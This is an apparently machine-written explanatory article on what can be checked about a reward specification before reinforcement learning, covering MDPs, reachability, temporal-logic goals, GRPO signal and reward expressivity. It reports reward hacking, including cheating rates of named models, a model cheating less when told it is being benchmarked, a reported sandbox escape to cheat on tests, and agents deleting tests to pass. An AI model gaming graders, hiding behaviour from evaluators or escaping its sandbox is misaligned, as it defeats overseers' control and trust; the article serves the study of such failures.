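# What can be proven about a reward specification before any training happens

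## What a reward specification is and what can be checked before training

In reinforcement learning, a computer system acts, a rule turns the result into a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The reward specification is that rule, together with whatever the designer derives it from: a few lines of code, stated preferences, a test suite, or a second neural network that has learned to score outputs.

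Errors in a reward specification are worth looking for before training, because training searches for high scores and does not repair the specification. If an error makes some unwanted behaviour score well, a more thorough search is more likely to find that behaviour. Rogero, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that each successful cheat during training also strengthens the tendency to cheat in later versions of the model.

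A designer can find some errors in a reward specification before training. Given a model of the task, the designer can sometimes prove that no behaviour earns the reward, or that running in circles earns more than finishing. Other properties can be measured, such as the share of wrong answers that a test suite passes. How much the designer can infer from these checks about the trained system is a separate and harder question.

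### Tasks, policies and returns

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities T(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

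A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Following it produces a run with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, and the return of the run is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so later rewards count for less. A reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps contributes 0.35 to the return at γ = 0.9 and 0.90 at γ = 0.99. γ is part of the specification because changing it can change which behaviour scores best.

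The value of a policy, J(π), is its expected return: the average over all the chance in the policy and in the environment. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write it in a form that much of the theory relies on. They define the visit counts F_π(s,a) as the expected discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s. Then

J(π) = Σ R(s,a)·F_π(s,a),

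where the sum runs over all pairs of state and action.

For example, a machine with one state and two buttons might run forever with discount factor γ = 0.9. The discounted number of presses is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A policy that presses the left button 30% of the time has visit counts of 3 for left and 7 for right. If the reward is 2 for left and 1 for right, the expected return is 3·2 + 7·1 = 13.

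In the formula, F contains everything about the policy and the environment, R contains everything about the reward, and expected return is linear in the visit counts. For example, if an operator flips a coin at the start and follows one of two policies for the whole run, the visit counts and the expected return are both halfway between those of the two policies. Geometrically, each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, the reward function is a direction, and the expected return is how far the point lies along that direction. Sorting the points by expected return gives the policy ordering, which is the ranking of all policies under a given reward.

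Designers often attach reward to a transition, R(s,a,s′), but the formula needs R(s,a). They can get R(s,a) by averaging over the possible next states, weighted by their transition probabilities. The converted reward is therefore valid only for the environment dynamics used in the average.

This framework also applies to language models. In the simplest case, the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the run ends after one step, so the return is the score of the response. For an agent doing a long coding job, the state has to include the files, the tool outputs and anything else the agent can affect.

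### A boat with two rewards

A boat starts at A, where it can idle or go to a buoy at B. From B it can return to A or go to the finish G, which ends the run. Every move succeeds. The designer wants the boat to finish, so the true reward is 10 for reaching G and 0 otherwise. To encourage progress, the designer trains on a reward that also gives 1 each time the boat goes from A to B.

| Position | Move | Next position | True reward | Proxy reward |
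|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | idle | A | 0 | 0 |
| A | go to B | B | 0 | 1 |
| B | return to A | A | 0 | 0 |
| B | enter G | G, run ends | 10 | 10 |

The toy example is based on a case Clark and Amodei described in 2016, in which a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. In the toy version, a boat that shuttles between A and B forever collects another reward of 1 on every lap but never finishes. Whether the total reward from those laps exceeds the reward for finishing depends on γ.

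The true reward expresses what the designer wants. The proxy reward is what the designer actually writes or learns, and training maximises it. For the boat, the true reward fits in one line, and the designer could have used it. Nobody has written down the true reward for a coding assistant or a chatbot. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats it as an unobserved function r*(x,y) of prompt and output, and counts a proxy as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the ordering that r* induces. Ordering is the right criterion because a proxy that adds 5 to the true reward of every response differs from r* everywhere but still ranks the responses to each prompt the same way.

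Reward specifications come in several forms. The designer of the boat race wrote reward code, which is a function written by hand. A designer can instead state preferences by listing which outcomes or policies should rank above others, but someone still has to find reward numbers that reproduce those rankings. A verifier is an automatic grader, such as a set of unit tests or a checker for mathematical answers, whose pass or fail result is the reward. A reward model is a network trained on comparisons between pairs of responses. People, or an AI system standing in for them, pick the better response in each pair, and the network learns to score it higher.

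Wang and colleagues argue that each learned or automatic form discards something. A reward model reduces many people's varied judgements to a single number. If an AI judge supplied the comparisons, the reward model also inherits that judge's blind spots. A verifier that checks only the final answer gives the same score to a valid derivation and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. Training with a reward model usually maximises the score minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting away from a reference policy, so a check on the reward model alone does not cover the penalty.

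Reward hacking occurs when proxy return rises during training while true return falls. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it more loosely, as models "converging on unintended solutions that provide a high reward". Reports on finished models use the term even more loosely, for any run in which an agent fools its grader. A clearer word for this is "exploit", meaning behaviour that scores well on the proxy but fails the intended task.

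Leading models still use exploits. In late 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, recorded cheating in 0.8% of runs by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% of runs by Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the tracker's figures for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8%. The low rates may understate how often these models cheat. In tentative tests of a different kind, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs. On one task, its rate fell from 34% to 7% after one line was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that 94% of agents cheated once they had seen a teammate's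 cheat accepted.

These rates describe finished models in test environments. They show that exploits are common and that capable agents use them, but they do not link any model's behavior to a particular fault in the reward it was trained on.

### What a check needs

Checks on a specification differ most in what the designer must already have in hand.

The easiest checks need only the reward. Someone can read the reward code, search a list of preferences for a cycle, or give a reward model pairs of texts that differ in one respect and compare the scores. OpenAI could have used that last check on a reward model it built to encourage a "Nerdy" persona. According to Rogero, the reward model scored outputs that mentioned goblins and gremlins above similar outputs that did not, models trained on it learned to mention creatures, and their outputs were then used to train further models. Comparing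 outputs with and without goblins would have exposed the bonus in an afternoon, but only if someone had thought to test for goblins.

Other checks need the dynamics as well. The boat's proxy reward gives 1 for each passage from A to B, with no cap on the total. Only the map shows that the boat can go back and repeat the passage. With both, the designer can compute any policy's visit counts and, from them, its expected return. But the map may be incomplete. Rogero reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out onto the internet during testing and attacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, apparently to cheat on their tests. A model of the environment that covered only the sandbox would not have included these actions, so even a sound theorem about that model would not have helped.

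A third group of checks compares the proxy with a reference for the true reward. In a toy problem, the reference is the true reward. In practice it is a stand-in, such as expert labels on a few thousand outputs or a second, stricter test suite that the training process never uses. The comparison can be no better than the stand-in, and it will miss any error that the proxy and the stand-in share.

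Some questions also require samples from the starting policy, the policy before reinforcement learning begins. A designer can run it a thousand times and count how often it earns any reward, or how many of the answers that a verifier passes are wrong. The second count also needs correct labels. These samples show behaviour that the system really produces, but they become less representative as training changes the policy. Wang and colleagues describe how strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that the evaluator's training data barely covered, and a sample from the start of training will contain few of those.

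### What a claim is about

"This list of preferences contains no cycle" is a claim about the reward specification. "The best policy under the proxy circles forever" is about the optimal policy, the one with the highest expected return. "This training run will produce a boat that circles" is about the policy that training produces. Algebra on R and F alone cannot settle this third kind of claim, because training often stops well short of the optimum. The second kind is easily mistaken for the third.

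| Question | What the check needs | What the answer is about |
|---|---|---|
| Do the stated preferences contain a cycle? | the preferences | the specification |
| Does circling earn more proxy return than finishing? | reward and dynamics | the reward's ranking of two policies |
| Which policy earns the most proxy return? | reward and dynamics | the optimal policy |
| How many wrong answers does the verifier pass? | correct labels, often samples as well | the specification |
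| How often does the system earn any reward now? | samples from the starting policy | where training begins |

None of the answers in the last column describes the trained policy specifically, but some claims still apply to it because they cover every policy. For example, if no policy can reach G, training will not find one that does, whichever algorithm is used and however long it runs. Skalse and colleagues similarly make no assumption about the path that optimisation takes. They call two rewards hackable if the rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. This breadth makes the conclusion weaker. If a pair of rewards is hackable, improving the proxy return could lower the true return, but the definition does not indicate how likely that is.

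### When passing a check carries no information

Call a specification good if training on it yields a policy that does the intended task, and bad if training yields an exploit. The worth of a passed check then comes down to one number, the likelihood ratio:

LR = P(pass | good) / P(pass | bad).

The ratio is the rate at which good specifications pass divided by the rate at which bad ones pass. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a specification is good after it passes equal the prior odds multiplied by this ratio.

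Suppose 80% of a team's specifications are good, so the odds that any one of them is good are 4 to 1. One check passes 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. A good specification is therefore 9.5 times as likely to pass as a bad one, and a pass raises the odds to 38 to 1, or a 97% chance that the specification is good. A different check passes 95% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. Its ratio is about 1.06, so a pass raises the chance only from 80% to 81%. With a ratio of exactly 1, a pass would not change the chance at all. Such a check is security theatre when someone presents it as assurance.

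A correct proof about a reward specification can still be uninformative. For example, it is easy to prove that the boat's proxy reward never exceeds 10 in a single step. The true reward also has this property, as does nearly every reward that anyone would write, good or bad, so passing this check is almost no evidence that the proxy is a good one.

Failing a check can be much stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose every good specification passes a check, but so do 98% of bad ones. A failure proves that the specification is bad. A pass is almost no evidence that it is good, because good specifications are only 1.02 times as likely to pass as bad ones. The check is still worth running if it takes little effort. It becomes misleading only when someone cites a pass in a safety document as a reason for confidence.

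The ratio depends on who writes the specifications and how the training works, as well as on the check itself. Estimating it takes a record of specifications that somebody checked, trained on and then followed up. The ratio also falls as designers use the check. A designer who sees a specification fail will revise it and try again, and a revision aimed at the check can pass without removing the fault. Bad specifications then pass more often, which increases the denominator and moves the ratio towards 1, where a pass no longer helps separate good specifications from bad ones.

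## Can the rewarded outcome be reached?

If a system never earns the reward, training gives it nothing to learn from, so it makes sense to check early that the rewarded outcome is reachable. "Reachable" has three meanings. In software verification, it means that some policy could get to the rewarded state. For people who write goals as logical formulas, it means that some policy can satisfy the formula, and they also need to know whether a policy could do so without doing the task. For someone about to train a language model, it means that this particular model will sometimes produce a rewarded answer.

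An outcome that some policy can reach may still be out of reach in practice for a particular model. For example, a correct proof of a hard theorem is a finite piece of text, so some policy outputs it every time, but a small language model might not produce it in a billion attempts.

### Can any policy get there?

The simplest check requires the designer to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. The designer marks the rewarded state, then marks every state that has an action with some chance of leading to a marked state, and repeats the second step until it adds no new states. If the starting state is still unmarked, no policy can earn the reward. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) points out that graph searches like this use only the structure of the MDP.

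When chance plays a part, the designer may also want the best achievable odds. The maximum reach probability V*(s) is the highest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching the target from state s. It is 1 at the target and 0 wherever the run has already ended somewhere else. In every other state,

V*(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s′|s,a)·V*(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. There is no reward term and no discount factor. Probabilistic model checkers, which are programs for verifying systems that involve chance, usually solve the equation by value iteration. They set V to 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else, compute the right-hand side for every state, and repeat with the new values.

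Suppose that entering the finish, G, from B in the boat task now works only 60% of the time. The current carries the boat back to A 30% of the time, and the boat hits rocks 10% of the time, which ends the run. The values for B rise from 0.6 to 0.78 to 0.834 and approach 0.857, the solution of V = 0.6 + 0.3V.

These values approach the answer from below, so they don't show how far away it is. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports that popular model checkers had no sound rule for when to stop until about a decade earlier. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) describes the remedy, which is to compute a second set of values that decreases from 1 and stop when the two sets nearly meet.

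For the boat, the upper values get stuck. The boat can idle at A forever, so the equation lets A keep its old value of 1. A region where a policy can stay forever is called an end component. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard repair, which merges each end component into one state and keeps only the actions that leave it. With A and B merged, the upper values fall to 0.9, 0.87, 0.861 and so on, approaching the lower values.

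*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) applied this kind of check before training, using the model checker UPPAAL on a left turn at an intersection. One query searched for any path that avoids collisions and stays on the road, and another searched for a safe path to the goal. If either search finds no path, Gu advises against running reinforcement learning at all. The two queries together took under 3 seconds. Building a safety shield, a filter that blocks unsafe actions during training, took about 30 seconds, and the slowest training run took 311 seconds. These timings come from one driving scenario, and exhaustive search slows down sharply as models grow.

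Skipping the check can cause more harm than wasted compute, because when the goal is out of reach, training still maximises whatever else the reward contains. Gu describes a car whose only route is permanently blocked. If the accumulated penalty for waiting exceeds the penalty for a collision, training can favour driving into the obstacle.

If the map is accurate, failing this check proves that the rewarded outcome can't be reached. In Gu's experiments, deliberately coarse sensor settings produced a poor map, and simulated cars came within the unsafe distance of an obstacle while following a strategy that the exhaustive search had approved. Finer settings removed the problem.

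Passing the reachability check is very little evidence that a reward is the intended one. The finish is equally reachable under the boat's true reward and under its proxy, so both pass. With language models, nearly every reward passes, because for any given string, some policy outputs it.

### Can the goal be met without doing the task?

Some goals are about a whole run rather than a single state. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for such goals that adds the operators X ("at the next step"), G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until") to ordinary logic. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives examples from standard control problems. "F goal" means a car eventually reaches its goal, "G up" means a pole always stays upright, and "F G up" means a pendulum eventually swings up and stays there. A model checker can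 handle such formulas by adding a small memory to the state to track progress through the formula. It then calculates a reach probability, as before.

A formula is realizable if some strategy satisfies it whatever the environment does. This is a stronger property than the existence of a path. Gu's two path queries succeed if everything, including the other cars' behaviour, goes well in at least one run. A further query searches for a strategy that stays safe however the other cars move. If a scenario passes the path queries but fails this one, safety depends on how the other cars happen to move.

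A realizable formula can still be too easy to satisfy. For example, a run in which nobody makes a request satisfies "every request is answered", or G(request → F answer), because an if-then statement is true whenever its first half is false. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. It does little harm when outsiders control the requests. But a help-desk system that can close its own intake form can get the full reward by closing it. Similarly, a coding agent that can delete its tests can satisfy "all tests pass" by deleting them all, since the statement is true when there are no tests.

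Before training, a designer can check whether a policy could satisfy the formula by preventing requests. Replacing "F answer" with "false" reduces the formula to "no request ever arrives". The designer then computes the highest probability with which any policy can make this true. If it is 1, some policy satisfies the original formula with certainty and never answers anything. Adding "at least one request arrives" is a weak repair, because the system could let in one easy request, answer it, and then close the request form. It is safer to give the system no control over whether requests arrive.

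Gu's driving formulas have a similar gap. A car can satisfy "never collide and never leave the road" by waiting as long as possible, so the second query adds the goal. But as printed, that query searches for a state in which the car is at the goal and not colliding, so it rules out an earlier crash only if the collision function stays true after a crash.

Even if the formula is realizable and not vacuous, a learner that does not know the transition probabilities may be unable to guarantee a good policy. The usual guarantee, called PAC ("probably approximately correct"), is that after a number of samples the designer can bound in advance, the learned policy is within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL goal has such a guarantee across all environments if and only if there is a fixed number H such that the first H steps of any run determine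 whether the run satisfies the goal.

Yang and colleagues give an example with two buttons, where the goal is to eventually reach a state h. Each press of the first button leads to h with probability p, each press of the second leads to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. Pressing the first button forever therefore reaches h with certainty, while pressing only the second never does. Until a press changes the state, the learner can only guess which button is which. They show that it needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. For δ = 0.1, that is 161 samples at p = 0.01, 1,609 at p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million at p = 0.000001. Since p is unknown, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough.

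A deadline removes the obstacle. If the goal is to reach h within 100 steps and p is one in a million, pressing the right button succeeds only about once in 10,000 runs, so pressing the wrong one lowers the chance of success by at most about 1 in 10,000.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues independently proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that no PAC algorithm exists for goals of the form "always stay safe". The probability of staying safe forever is 1 if the chance of disaster at each step is exactly zero, but 0 if that chance is one in a million, and no finite sample reliably separates the two cases.

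They also found that turning such goals into ordinary rewards can change which policy is optimal. Suppose reaching the target earns 1 and γ is 0.9. A route that certainly arrives, but after 30 steps, has an expected return of about 0.042. A gamble that arrives at once with probability 0.1 and otherwise fails for good has an expected return of 0.1, so training favours the gamble. Alur and colleagues constructed a four-state task in which, whatever discounted reward the designer writes, some transition probabilities make the wrong policy optimal. A designer who knows the dynamics can avoid this by choosing γ close enough to 1.

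Later researchers got further by adding assumptions or by settling for success in the limit:

- *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) recovers a PAC guarantee, but the number of samples depends on how long a run takes to show its long-term behaviour.
- *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that every LTL goal converts into a long-run average reward with a finite memory, and that a learner can converge on the best policy in the limit.
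- Palasamudram and colleagues guess the smallest transition probability and halve the guess at each stage. With probability 1, every policy after some finite stage is optimal, but that stage depends on the unknown dynamics.
- Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, reach the best policy in the limit without estimating the transition probabilities. With 10,000 states and 10 actions, their table has 100,000 entries where a full model could need a billion. The designer must first merge any end components, which requires knowing which transitions are possible.

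The impossibility results matter less for language models because a training episode has a length limit, so its outcome is always settled within a fixed number of steps. But there are so many possible texts that a PAC bound that grows with the number of states is too large to be useful in practice. Whether training reaches the rewarded outcome depends on which texts the model actually produces.

### Will the starting policy ever produce it?

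Many developers train language models with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each prompt, the model generates a group of G answers, and the verifier scores each one 0 (fail) or 1 (pass). The advantage of an answer is its score minus the group's average, and some versions also divide by the spread of scores. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all the answers fail or all of them pass, each score equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the group contributes no signal.

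If each answer succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all G answers in a group fail is (1 − p)^G. With p = 0.001 and G = 16, this is 0.999¹⁶, or about 98.4%. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group has both successes and failures as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, which is close to G·p when p is small.

| Success rate | All 16 fail | All 16 pass | Mixed group |
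|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 98.4% | 0% | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 85.1% | 0% | 14.9% |
| 0.1 | 18.5% | 0% | 81.5% |
| 0.5 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 0% | 85.1% | 14.9% |

The same calculation applies to exploits. If the starting policy produces an exploit at a rate of 0.001, the exploit appears in about 159 of every 10,000 groups. When the other 15 answers in its group fail, the exploit has an advantage of 15/16 and each of the others has −1/16. If the model cannot do the task honestly, those 159 groups are the only ones with any signal, and all of it favours the exploit. The exploit has less of an advantage on a task where half the honest answers pass, because those answers get the same reward. Impossible prompts in a training set are therefore wasteful and can also reinforce exploits.

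A quick look at the model's outputs will probably miss an exploit this rare. A sample of 100 answers has about a 90% chance of containing no example. A 95% chance of seeing one requires roughly 3,000 answers, whereas training on 10,000 groups draws 160,000 answers.

Prompts with no successes are common. On the hard problems in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts. Supplying the opening part of a reference solution made many of the remaining problems learnable. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends logging from the first step the share of groups whose scores are all identical.

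Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested whether a more sophisticated algorithm could raise a success rate of zero. A model with 1.5 billion parameters had to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches, each ten nodes long, and it never found one. They tried four training methods, including ones that reward intermediate steps or encourage varied answers, and all four ended with a success rate of zero. Two of the methods score a step by how much it changes the chance of eventual success, so every step scores zero when no continuation succeeds.

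Adding easier graphs to the training set worked, with no change to the algorithm or the reward, but only for some kinds of easier graph. Graphs with five branches of five nodes helped, while graphs with two branches of five nodes did not, apparently because the model learned to explore only two branches. A mixture of all the sizes also worked, so the designer did not have to pick the right one in advance. This is one model on one artificial task, but it is a clear counterexample to the idea that a model with a starting success rate of zero cannot learn to reach the rewarded outcome.

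Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that the starting policy's coverage predicts the result of training, in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They fine-tuned two models, with 8 and 12 billion parameters, on many different sets of worked examples, and then ran reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Before the reinforcement learning, they measured pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct, and pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 answers is correct. Across the sets of examples, pass@64 had rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.98 with the final results, compared with 0.69 and 0.70 for pass@1.

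That result is strong but narrow in scope. Kang and colleagues left a third model out of the quantitative tests because its final scores hardly varied with the fine-tuning. They also compared starting policies under the same training setup for each model, so the study provides little evidence about which of two rewards would train better. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-fail prompts and relative performance, but it measured both during training. Better models fail fewer prompts anyway, so this is weaker evidence that the share predicts performance.

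Coverage is also not a hard limit. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model learned to write formal specifications for programs. Within 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 33 problems that its starting model missed, and missed only one that the starting model solved. The starting model may have been able to solve some of those 33, but only rarely. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

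Sampling the starting policy reveals more about what training will do than the other reachability checks. But the result depends on the starting model as well as the reward, so a designer who changes the model has to sample again. In Prakash and Buvanesh's experiments, a model first trained on the five-branch graphs solved about 65% of the ten-branch ones under the same pass-or-fail reward, which the original model had never earned.

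## Can any reward function express the stated preferences?

Designers often know which outcomes they prefer before they have any reward numbers. Sometimes no reward function reproduces those preferences, so every reward they could train on ranks some outcomes wrongly. Designers can sometimes discover this before training, because theorems give the exact conditions under which a suitable reward exists.

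### From preferences to rewards

The oldest of these theorems is the expected-utility theorem, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It is about preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Someone's preferences meet the theorem's four conditions if and only if there is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

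| Condition | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The person can compare any two lotteries, if only to call them equally good | Having no view on whether a blunt answer beats a kind one |
| Transitivity | Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | Preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which is better | Preferring A to B, but a coin flip between B and C to a coin flip between A and C |
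| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing every gamble that carries any risk of C, however small |

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) proves the theorem in Lean 4, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. This confirms that the conclusion follows from the conditions, which few people had doubted. Designers still need to know whether their own preferences meet the conditions, and they cannot use Lean to find out.

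A utility for whole runs still has to be turned into a reward for single steps. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) points out that a designer can always define the reward for a step as the amount by which it raises the utility of the run so far. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened in the run, while the Markov reward used in standard reinforcement learning depends only on the current transition.

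They proved that a Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences meet a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utility, for any first step t and any two continuations A and B,

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t)·[u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1 and does not depend on A or B. If A is better than B by 10 and γ(t) is 0.9, then A must still be better by 9 when t comes first. A shared first step can weaken a preference, but it cannot reverse one or create one where there was none. When the condition holds, u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(A), which is a discounted sum of rewards.

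The discount in this theorem can vary from step to step, whereas most training uses a fixed discount. According to Bowling and colleagues, Pitis argued in 2019 that a fixed discount cannot capture all the preferences that people might consider rational.

Ordinary errands can break the fifth condition. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent on a grid earns 1 for visiting the coffee machine and then the office. Walking into the office is worth more than walking down a corridor only after the agent has visited the coffee machine. Because that first step creates the preference, no reward based only on the agent's position and move can express the task.

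### Finding a reward or proving that none exists

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives algorithms that either find a Markov reward that expresses a task or determine that none exists. The designer can state the task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of runs of a fixed length, and the paper gives an algorithm for each. It considers only deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state.

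For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm computes the visit counts of every acceptable policy and every unacceptable "neighbour", a policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state. All the acceptable policies must have the same expected return, and it must exceed every neighbour's by at least ε. These requirements are linear in the unknown rewards because a policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards weighted by its visit counts. The algorithm can therefore use a linear program, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to find the rewards with the largest ε. If no positive ε is possible, no Markov reward expresses the task.

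For the boat with γ = 0.9, suppose the only acceptable policy is to go to B and then enter G. Its visit counts are 1 for going to B and 0.9 for entering G. One neighbour idles at A forever, with a visit count of 10 for idling. The other shuttles between A and B, with 5.26 for going to B and 4.74 for returning. The program needs rewards that satisfy

R(go) + 0.9·R(enter) ≥ 10·R(idle) + ε

R(go) + 0.9·R(enter) ≥ 5.26·R(go) + 4.74·R(return) + ε.

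A reward of 10 for entering G and 0 for everything else satisfies both, with ε = 9.

Other wishes have no solution. Suppose a machine alternates between two states whatever it does, and has the same two actions in each. The designer wants it to use the same action in both states and doesn't mind which. Write J(1,2) for the expected return of the policy that takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. With γ = 0.9 the discounted number of visits is 5.26 to the first state and 4.74 to the second, so

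J(i,j) = 5.26·R(first state, i) + 4.74·R(second state, j).

Adding up the returns of the two matching policies uses each of the four rewards once. So does adding up the returns of the two mismatched policies. Therefore

J(1,1) + J(2,2) = J(1,2) + J(2,1).

If both matching policies scored higher than both mismatched ones, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible for any choice of rewards. Abel and colleagues use the opposite task, "a different action in each state", and report that changing γ or the transitions does not make it expressible.

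Their proof also gives designers a test they can often do by hand. If a Markov reward expresses a set of acceptable policies, you can get from any policy in the set to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without leaving the set. The two matching policies fail this test because changing one action in either of them produces a mismatch. "Always move in the same direction" fails on a grid for the same reason.

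A failure is not always serious. A designer might list "idle at A, and enter G from B" as acceptable but leave out "idle at A, and return from B". A boat that follows either policy never reaches B, so the two have identical visit counts and every reward function scores them equally. The designer can add the second policy to the list without accepting any new behavior.

Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward function. Sets were less likely to have one when their policies were less alike. Real tasks are not random sets, so these results can't be used to estimate how often a designer will run into the problem.

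In a separate experiment on a 4-by-3 grid, an agent trained on a reward constructed by the algorithm quickly learned one of the two acceptable policies. An agent trained on the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for a fire, ended up behaving slightly differently because that reward made different policies optimal. The constructed reward predicted the outcome of training well here, but the grid was small enough for training to get close to the optimum.

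The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of policies or runs that the designer lists. Ten states with four actions each already allow 4¹⁰, or about a million, deterministic policies. The designer must also know the transition probabilities, and the answer may not carry over to other environments. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even if no single reward works in both.

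### Adding memory to the state

The usual fix for the coffee errand is a reward machine, a small finite-state machine that runs alongside the environment. It changes state when it receives a label such as "coffee" or "office", and gives rewards on those changes. If the agent can see the machine's state as well as its own position, the reward is Markov again. The example's grid has 108 positions, so tracking whether the agent has visited the coffee machine doubles the number of states to 216.

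The same repair works for "same action in both states". The machine stores the last action and gives a reward of 1 whenever the next one matches. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines can produce some policy orderings that Markov rewards cannot. Temporal logic can express some of these too, but when the policies and the environment are deterministic, a formula only sorts policies into those that satisfy it and those that do not, so it cannot strictly rank three policies.

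A reward machine depends on its labels, so if an agent can trigger the coffee detector without fetching coffee, the machine advances anyway. Parac and colleagues deal with the milder problem of detectors that are noisy because of imperfect sensors, not because an agent has learned to cause false readings. Their method keeps a running estimate of which events have really happened, and agents trained with it performed about as well as agents given handcrafted machines.

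Memory also helps with some goals that involve risk. Suppose a run first gives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then lets the agent choose a second reward of 0 or 1, and the designer wants to maximize the average return minus λ times the variance of the return. Always choosing 1 gives a return of 1 or 2, with mean 1.5 and variance 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a return of 1. For λ above 2, the second policy is better, but an agent that cannot remember the first reward cannot follow it. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth condition and fix it by adding the first reward to the state.

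But that repair only recovers the best policy. With λ = 3, the designer's formula ranks a certain return of 1 above a certain return of 0. It also ranks a certain return of 0 above a coin flip between the two, which scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. Together, these rankings violate the independence axiom, so no reward function can reproduce the whole ranking, no matter how much the agent remembers.

Hard limits on averages cause the same problem. Suppose a taxi firm wants as many fares as possible, with at most one complaint a day on average. Fast driving brings 10 fares and 2 complaints a day, slow driving brings 4 fares and no complaints, and staying parked brings neither. The firm prefers slow to fast, because fast breaks the limit. But if a coin flip keeps the taxi parked half the time, fast driving averages 5 fares and 1 complaint, slow driving averages 2 fares and no complaints, and the firm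 prefers fast. The firm's best plan is to choose between fast and slow by coin flip each day, which averages 7 fares and 1 complaint. Under any reward function, the expected return of that plan is halfway between the returns of fast and slow, so it cannot beat both.

The taxi firm's wish is reasonable, even though it violates independence, a condition for using a single reward function. A designer with good reason to violate this condition can use a training method that takes the limit as a separate constraint. A designer who wants safety to outrank everything else can do the same. That preference violates continuity, because with ordinary rewards a large enough gain elsewhere always outweighs a small enough increase in the chance of an accident.

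The Markov restriction matters much less for a language model. The state usually contains the whole conversation, so the reward for a finished response can depend on anything in the text. The conditions on lotteries still apply, and transitivity is the most likely to fail because the preferences usually come from many people.

### When people disagree

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses a classic example with three equally large groups of raters and three responses. The first group ranks the responses X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Two thirds of the raters therefore prefer X to Y, two thirds Y to Z, and two thirds Z to X. Every rater is consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop called a Condorcet cycle.

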